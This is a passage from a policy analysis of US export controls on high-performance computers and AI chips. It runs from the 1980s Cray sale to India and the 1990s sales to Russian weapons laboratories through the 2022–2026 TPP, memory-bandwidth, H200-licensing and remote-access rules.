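India was one of those countries, and it wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on weaker ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The same machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that in October 1987 India settled for a one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for.

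*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States also barred space and nuclear research on the computer and kept it under direct American security until 1994. These conditions seem to have had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper's complaint that engineers had been refused time on the computer for "urgent calculations" on a fighter aircraft and a missile. Cray used the story to argue that its safeguards worked. The company had sales to protect, but the complaint is more convincing because it came from the Indian side.

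For a second sale, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science, but US officials argued for two years about how to keep it away from weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. India could use the Param for nuclear work without anyone's permission, and Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy.

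Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale, said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He had a point, since the Param was still far less powerful than the best Crays. But the refusal also left the United States with no control over how India used its computer, which India had built from unrestricted parts.

### How the limit rose from 195 to 190,000

US rules measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table shows the level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China, India and Russia.

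| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Ordinary computers also improved quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

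Officials based the limits on the computers that would soon be on the market. In August 2000 the industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available within months, so the government set the limit at 28,000. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found that officials had given much less attention to military value. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the range the August decision had just freed. The president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security.

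Such an assessment would have been difficult, because an application that ran on a fast machine might have run on a slower one too. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a 958-MTOPS Cray. The same computer can also be worth more to one country than to another. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) summarises an Energy Department study which found that a computer's benefit to a nuclear weapons programme depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good data from nuclear tests. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers.

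The greatest weakness was clustering, the technique behind the Param. By 2000, builders had linked uncontrolled computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had no manufacturer's software and had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

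Controls on single machines once had some value. In 1998 GAO found that China, India and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that their own machines were well behind. It criticised the government for loosening the limits without evidence that computers had become impossible to control. In 2000 GAO judged the same control system ineffective, mainly because of clustering.

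### The computers that reached Russian weapons laboratories

The limits announced in 1995 were higher for civilian buyers than for military ones, so exporters had to determine whether each buyer was civilian or military. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies took over much of the screening, but some of the information they needed was available only to the government.

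In autumn 1995 two American companies applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. The stated purpose was to monitor pollution. Johnson (1997) testified in *Sales of High Performance Computers to Russia's Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* that the government returned the applications without a decision because it knew too little about how Russia would use the machines. The laboratories then got American computers without licences.

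Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 in 1996. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had promised to use them to model pollution and study the safety of nuclear power plants, so it thought it didn't need a licence. Russian officials later said the computers would help maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The company pleaded guilty and paid a $1 million criminal fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

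An IBM subsidiary in Moscow sold 17 computers that went to the Arzamas-16 laboratory. It told IBM's headquarters that they were for oil-field research, according to the Washington Post's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). According to the Justice Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998), the subsidiary admitted it had reason to believe the laboratory would use them for nuclear weapons work. It paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

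Johnson estimated that Russia's military laboratories probably had nothing faster than about 3,500 MTOPS before these sales. Chelyabinsk-70 could cluster its new computers to reach about 9,000 MTOPS, or about 14,000 with other machines that a Russian minister said the country had acquired. Both clustered speeds exceeded the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers.

The United States asked for the IBM machines back, but Russia refused. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre that opened in the same town in October 1999. By then the weapons laboratory had been able to use them for nearly three years. Inspections could not have shown how it used them, because GAO found that American checks on exported computers confirmed only where a machine was.

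### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a licence for chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second figure limited the speed of the links between chips because of clustering. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among many chips, which must repeatedly exchange results and spend more time waiting if the links are slow. The limit might therefore let a buyer have a fast chip for ordinary work while making a large training cluster less efficient.

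A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. Nvidia's A100 did, so the company made a version for China, the A800, with the same TPP but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, and Nvidia could sell it in China even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

The slower links did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it was released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The limit did create extra work for its engineers, who had to write special software to reduce the time lost to communication between chips.

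In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence for a data-centre chip. The new rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres.

If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but a server with all four would be roughly as powerful as the original. Each smaller chip would still have the H100's performance density of about 19. The 2023 rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covered the smaller chips as well.

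A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these to China only after notifying the government, which could require a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The table compares the H20 with Nvidia's other chips, using speeds without sparsity.

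| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Under | Under |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over | Over |

Because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100. A Chinese company could therefore still build a large cluster, but it would need about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. At Nvidia's rated maximum power, those H20s would use almost four times as much electricity as the H100.

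### Why memory bandwidth entered the rules

The H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and can read them about 48 times. For a single user, the H20 could produce text slightly faster than the H100, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. A company that serves many users at once can read the weights once for a whole group of requests, so the H100's faster arithmetic gives it an advantage there.

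In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The restriction covered memory sold separately, which a Chinese chipmaker could add to its own processors, but not the memory already inside an H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China, and this requirement referred to memory bandwidth and link speed. The government relented that summer, and its January 2026 ceilings for chips such as the H200 combine TPP with memory bandwidth.

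Officials thus added or changed a measure each time engineers found a way to build a useful chip below the old limit. These changes made the rules better at describing powerful chips but did not show which military uses needed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, lists military planning, logistics, radar and jamming among the uses of advanced AI but gives no performance level for any of them. In 2000, GAO had criticized computer controls for much the same gap.

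The limit may make little difference to a small military project, because a delay of less than a day would not make anyone abandon it. If memory were not a problem, one H20 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the estimated computation behind ChatBIT in about 18 hours, compared with just under three for an H100.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on chips, just as they weaken a FLOP cap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this process. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations:

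performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect). A capability that only the biggest spenders have today will spread to others, but by then the biggest spenders will usually have something better.

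The research group Epoch AI, using language models from 2012 to 2023, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A cluster at the US remote-access threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, running at 40% of its peak speed, needs about 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. Two years later, after three halvings, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 48 days. The training would take about 118 days with a halving time of 14 months, and about 14 days with a halving time of 5 months.

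By the end of the same two years, a 386-day run would produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A leading company with a hundred times as much computing power would also gain eightfold, so it would keep its hundredfold advantage.

Export controls act mainly on f_h, by preventing the recipient from buying better hardware. They affect f_a much less, because developers can learn new methods from published papers and their own experiments. A country restricted to H20s would miss the next generation of chips but could still benefit from better algorithms.

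Whether the leaders' advantage matters depends on the military task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is of little use. Face recognition, for example, already has very low error rates. If a vehicle-recognition system is accurate enough for a missile, a rival's slightly better system does not make the missile less dangerous, so the access effect gradually makes the limit ineffective. A lead in performance remains valuable in more competitive tasks, such as jamming an enemy's radar or breaking into its networks.

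In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time and uses only the models they train themselves, then relax both assumptions. Leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows the access effect. But if one of these companies releases its weights, or a spy steals them, the recipient gets the capability without paying for the training.

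### The case against compute thresholds, and what they can still do

Critics object that computation is a poor guide to danger. Pilz and colleagues themselves note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed in the same year. They suggest that such biological design tools could help someone develop a bioweapon. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold chosen today may soon no longer cover the models it was meant for.

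Another objection is that the total computation used to train a model leaves out what it uses afterward. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model gave better answers when it spent longer working through a problem. Users can also have a model make many attempts and pick the best one. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two FLOP per weight for each token. A 70-billion-weight model therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much to produce 100,000. The longer attempt may give a much better answer, even though the training total is the same.

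This is a serious problem for rules based on training totals, such as the European Union's figure of 10^25 FLOP. It is less serious for limits on chips, because a recipient needs chips to run models as well as to train them. With fewer chips, the recipient can make fewer long attempts or run fewer copies of the model at once. But the limit has to account for how well a chip runs models, and TPP alone greatly underestimated this for the H20.

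Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a limit buys time. Pilz and colleagues argue that the period between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others is valuable, because governments and companies can use it to prepare defences. Their model allows a rough estimate of its length:

delay = halving time × log2(leader's computation / recipient's computation)

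If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a recipient with a tenth of the leader's computation and no growth in supply reaches that capability about 27 months after the leader. Epoch AI's range for the halving time gives a delay of 17 to 47 months. The delay adds to B, the recipient's breakout time, but only for capabilities that need large amounts of computation. For ChatBIT, it would have added hours. Most of the delay disappears if someone releases the weights of a comparable model.

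Officials can also revise the limit, as they did in 2023. But to keep a particular capability out of reach, they would have to lower it as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months, a limit of 2,400 TPP would have to fall to 300 after two years. The RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card that Nvidia released in 2021, already has a TPP of about 800. Every change to the MTOPS limits in the table raised them, because officials would not restrict computers that ordinary people could buy.

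A government that only wants to preserve a lead can raise the limit when its own companies get better chips, as long as the gap remains large enough to matter. The recipient's armed forces would keep improving under such a policy, and the supplier would be betting that its own forces improve at least as fast.

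## Licences that depend on who uses the chips and for what

Unlike a performance limit, which applies equally to all buyers, a licence lets officials consider who is buying and why. In 2026 the United States issued two rules on AI chips that work this way. The January rule lets Chinese companies buy chips that officials had normally refused them, if the exporter meets certain conditions. The November rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

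### The chips that China could apply for

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule that put this into effect in January, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so officials can still refuse any application.

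To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, while AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and reads 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both limits. The limits are therefore just high enough to admit two products that American companies were already selling, much as the old computer limits followed the market. They are also generous by recent standards, since the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits.

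The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in another country, officials still start from a presumption of denial.

### What the exporter has to certify

The rule in the Federal Register (2026) contains nine certifications. Some concern performance or supply and would make equal sense for any buyer, while others concern who will use the chips.

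| Condition | What it limits | Who can check it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below both ceilings, and an independent US laboratory tests samples | Performance | Nobody needs to, because the test comes before export |
| Sales to China delay no American order and take no factory capacity from American users | Supply | BIS, from company records |
| China gets at most half as much of the product as American customers have bought | Supply | BIS, from company records |
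| No military or weapons use or user, including over a network | Military use | The buyer, and BIS if it can get evidence |
| The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists certain remote users | Military use | The buyer, and BIS if it can get evidence |
| Cloud companies and their customers restrict who receives models trained on the chips | Military use | The buyer, and BIS if it can get evidence |
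| The buyer keeps the chips physically secure | Theft and diversion | The buyer, and BIS if it can get evidence |

The 50% cap is calculated from everything American customers have bought since the product went on sale. The legal text measures it in total TPP and the introduction in units shipped, which are equivalent for a single model of chip. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. As Americans move to newer chips, they will buy fewer H200s, and the Chinese allowance will almost stop growing. The cap thus protects an American lead in computing, which is one of the purposes BIS gives for its conditions, but it does not steer the chips towards civilian users and away from arms makers.

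The laboratory test is also unrelated to the buyer. The laboratory must be American, have no financial stake in the sale, and do its work in the United States. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), BIS announced the test as a check on "performance and security". But the figures that the laboratory must confirm under the legal text all measure performance: TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips. The test can catch an exporter that ships a faster chip than the one on its licence.

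To meet the conditions on military use, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. A civilian contractor can also fall under these conditions, because US export rules treat any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses as a military end user. The buyer must not give military end users remote access to the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any customers who will rent the chips and are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or belong to companies based there.

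### The model may travel further than the chip

The January conditions also cover the models that customers train. If a Chinese cloud company buys H200s and rents them out, neither the company nor its customers may pass on weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a military user remote access to a model trained on the chips.

On a plain reading, this would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on its H200s, since anyone could then download them. This matters in practice because Alibaba both rents out computing power and releases open-weight models. But the certification applies only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power. A company that keeps all its chips for its own work could buy them with no military purpose, train a general model and publish the weights. The army could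 then download the weights without becoming a customer.

Norinco's military vehicle, for example, ran on DeepSeek's open-weight models, which Norinco could use without owning the chips that trained them. A rule that tracks the chips can miss this kind of transfer even if every buyer tells the truth.

### Who looks after the chips have arrived

BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it chooses. The rule does not set a schedule of visits or require buyers to admit inspectors, although individual licences may add conditions. It also does not require the chips to report their location. In practice, American officials need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to visit a Chinese buyer. Such a visit could confirm that the chips were in the right building, but GAO found in the 1990s that checks on exported computers could confirm nothing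 more.

The remaining evidence comes from the buyer, which describes its procedures for screening customers, names its remote users, and tells the exporter about its security. BIS can compare the names with its lists of banned companies. This is useful against a careless buyer, but a buyer that wanted to help the army would leave the relevant customer out.

BIS also has limited staff to look for omissions. At a House hearing in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the bureau, described its enforcement unit as overburdened, according to Legis1. He was defending a request for another $215 million, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

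The January rule defines forbidden uses fairly well but does little to help the supplier notice them. Of the five premises, it partly meets Separation on paper and relies largely on the buyer for Warning.

### What the government approved and what Nvidia shipped

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on the licences. Eastland and Ford of Bloomberg found in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter. Four well-known companies had permission to buy 272,000 of them by May.

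| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| Baidu and BYD | 47,000 together | 47,000 together | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |

The document does not specify which chips these buyers wanted. If Alibaba's approved chips were all H200s and it ran them as one cluster at 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days. The approvals were therefore large enough to matter for training the biggest models, even though Alibaba got less than a tenth of what it asked for.

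Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved its purchase. The Pentagon added the other three in February but soon withdrew that version of the list, so they were not formally on it when BIS approved their licences. Being on the list does not by itself prevent a company from getting chips, because the January rule excludes military end users and companies on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, and the Pentagon keeps its list under a different law.

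A Pentagon listing does not prove that a company's chips serve the Chinese army. The law allows the Pentagon to name companies for several kinds of connection with China's military or defence industry. Tencent called its listing a mistake. Still, BIS approved Tencent as a buyer, accepting that its chips would have a civilian use, even though the Pentagon regarded the company as linked to the military.

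Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. In May, Reuters reported that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but that none had received any. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal". Shepardson and Freifeld reported this for Reuters and also found that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE had joined the approved buyers.

Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or around a tenth of the approved number. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. Substantial trade under the January policy has therefore lasted only a few months, and the licensing data cannot show how buyers used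 the chips they received.

### The argument over the January rule

Opposition in Congress came from both parties. At a hearing the day after BIS released the rule, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict exports of certain AI chips to China (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

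The critics' case does not depend on any buyer lying. If Alibaba runs its shops on American chips, the Chinese-made chips it would otherwise have bought become available to others, including the army. A general model that a company trains for its customers may also be good at summarising intercepted messages. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a company that signs an honest declaration may have little choice if an official later asks for help.

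These points all concern events outside the licensed transaction, so stricter paperwork would not address them. How much they matter depends on how many chips are sold. A few thousand H200s would free up few Chinese chips, while 880,000 could free up a great many if Chinese factories were producing enough for the army to benefit.

Nvidia responded to the November disclosures by saying that licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with US export law. When lobbying for permission, the companies had argued that sales to China helped American national security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the thinking behind such claims, which is that American chips may keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers, while controls may encourage China to develop its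 own.

The best argument for the January rule is that a licence imposes conditions that a refusal would not. A Chinese company buying under the licence gives BIS a list of remote users and accepts a condition on passing on weights, neither of which it does if it buys only Chinese chips. The licensed chips are two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and their quantity is limited by the exporter's American sales. Eastland and Ford report that the US government would also take a quarter of the revenue, though that condition is not among the nine in the rule's text and has no bearing on military use.

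This defence is reasonable if the aim is to preserve a lead while learning something about the buyers, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that the chips will stay in civilian work. The lists and promises are valuable only if BIS can detect false ones, and the critics can fairly ask how it would do that.

### Chips that reached China without a licence

Licence conditions bind only those who apply for a licence. On the same day as Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, three people faced charges over about $2.5 billion of American technology. If the allegations are accurate, that scheme alone was worth slightly more than Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the three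 months to October.

These two cases involve chips that went to China illegally, but neither establishes that the army used them. A smuggled H200 may well have been used to train a shopping model, for which the buyer could later have applied for a licence.

In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a military customer, China's National University of Defense Technology. US officials believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had known the university was behind a customer with a different name. Better inspection of the goods would not have helped, because the supplier's local staff already had the information that would have stopped the sale, as was the case at IBM's Moscow subsidiary in the 1990s.

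Diversion through third countries has led to charges elsewhere too. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. The government said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The charges did not include any claim about military use.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent American computing power without importing chips. BIS had long held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it reaffirmed this advice in 2014 (Wiley Rein, 2026). After the United States tightened its chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. New data centres there sold computing time to companies in China, and this appeared to be legal (National Law Review, 2026).

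The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the November rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

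Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries anywhere. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case.

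The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, but far fewer of the newest chips would reach it. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s would exceed it, as would four cabinets of its GB300 system. The limit is less than half the yearly allowance for a single customer under the previous administration's "diffusion" rule. That rule sorted countries into tiers, and the November rule cancels it.

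### How the November rule counts

If the retailer moves half its thousand H100s from Malaysia to a second data centre in Thailand, each site provides it with about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. But if the two sites share work as a single pool, BIS counts them as "linked data centers" and adds them together. The total is about 15.8 million, so the chips need a licence. A digital connection is enough to link them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS counts by data centre or linked group, so the figure does not measure how much computing power a particular Chinese company has in total.

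BIS also applies an older control from 2023, which it now reads as covering a data centre that devotes more than half its computing power to a single Chinese company. An arrangement can meet one test without meeting the other. If the retailer rented 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it would have 60% of the computing power but only about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new limit. If it rented 1,000 of 100,000 H100s, it would exceed the new limit with only 1% of the computing power.

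BIS maintains that the older control always meant this, so data centres may have been breaking it since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, which understates the objection, because companies had relied on the bureau's earlier advice about renting. Nvidia seems to have been preparing for a similar test. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, the company had told data-centre operators earlier in November that non-Chinese companies must account for 51% of their business.

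BIS relies on chip sellers and data centres to find out who is renting the chips. The seller has to ask the data centre how it screens its customers and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is an improvement on 1996, when Silicon Graphics could accept a Russian weapons laboratory's promise and ship without a licence.

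The questions also cover intermediaries. Holland & Knight explains that if a company in Singapore rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that counts as access for the Chinese company. Documents can establish ownership and contracts more easily than what a program does with the chips, and the rule does not require that last piece of information for most customers.

Chips already in a foreign data centre can become subject to the licence requirement when the operator takes on a large Chinese customer, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Another article in the National Law Review (2026) notes that sellers who ship without a licence now have to warn recipients that this can happen. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to judge from results how BIS will decide these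 applications.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering it. This exclusion makes some sense because American authorities can search a building in Virginia, but the company gets the same computing power as it would from exported chips.

The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over cloud services, but Congress had not done so. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The Response premise depends on the legal basis, because a supplier that a court might overrule is less able to cut anyone off.

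### Five countries where the destination is enough

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company, but the exporter must report each sale, including the number of chips and their TPP, by the start of the following month. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

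This is a control on the input, and officials can apply it without classifying any program as civilian or military. It also gives the five governments a reason to watch data centres themselves. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and that Malaysia's trade minister had already said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The control also burdens ordinary companies. A Thai hospital group, for example, now needs an American licence to import advanced chips.

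### Whether shopping recommendations can be carved out

The retailer's best option is the exception for commercial recommender systems. An exporter does not need the data-centre licence if Chinese companies use the computing power they receive only for such systems and the exporter reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists what the report must contain, including the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also stresses the reporting requirement.

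The definition separates recommenders from other AI by what they produce. A recommender uses records of what people have viewed and bought to rank existing items. A system that writes text, draws pictures or produces software is outside the exception, even if an online shop uses it to describe its products. An observer who could see the program's outputs could usually tell the two apart, but would have more trouble with a modern recommender that uses a language model internally to interpret what shoppers want, because the same model could also generate text.

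But the line between ordering and generating does not match the one between civilian and military. Most civilian AI, from customer-service chatbots to weather models, falls outside the exception, and some military AI generates no new content. The retailer's vehicle detector, for instance, only labels photographs. Lavender, one of the Israeli systems that Khlaaf and colleagues discuss, reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and a program that does this is not very different from one that scores products.

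BIS deals with this by including the purpose in the definition. The system must rank or suggest "commercial products, services, or content" to users, so a system that ranked suspects would not qualify. The definition also requires that the system be used exclusively for this purpose. On paper, only the retailer's Monday use is exempt.

Under the November rule, a large Chinese customer needs a licence for every use except the one BIS has named, whereas the general-purpose criterion for chemicals permits every peaceful use. The November rule is easier for suppliers to apply, because they only have to check whether the work is a recommender and do not have to recognise every form that military work can take. However, it also requires a licence for many harmless uses.

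The supplier would still have to notice a change in how the chips are used. The adaptation behind ChatBIT needed an estimated 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform that in about ten seconds, not counting the time to load the model and data. An exclusive-use requirement is very strict if ten seconds of other use can breach it, but an operator that checks invoices once a month has almost no chance of noticing the breach.

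The retailer could also have done that work more easily through a data centre. Under the new control, a data centre needs no licence if it provides Chinese companies with fewer than about 760 H100s in total, whatever those companies run on them. Older rules on military users may still apply, but only if someone knows about the use.

Even the retailer cannot yet be sure it is exempt. Katten points out that the rule's introduction lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, while the legal text exempts them without a time limit. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

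## Access to models without the weights

A data centre that rents out chips usually can't see what its customers' programs do. A supplier that hosts a finished model handles every request on its own machines, so it can let customers use the model while trying to block particular uses.

In the 1990s the United States similarly let everyone use the Global Positioning System (GPS) but reserved the best accuracy for its own armed forces and their allies.

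### The GPS signal with a built-in error

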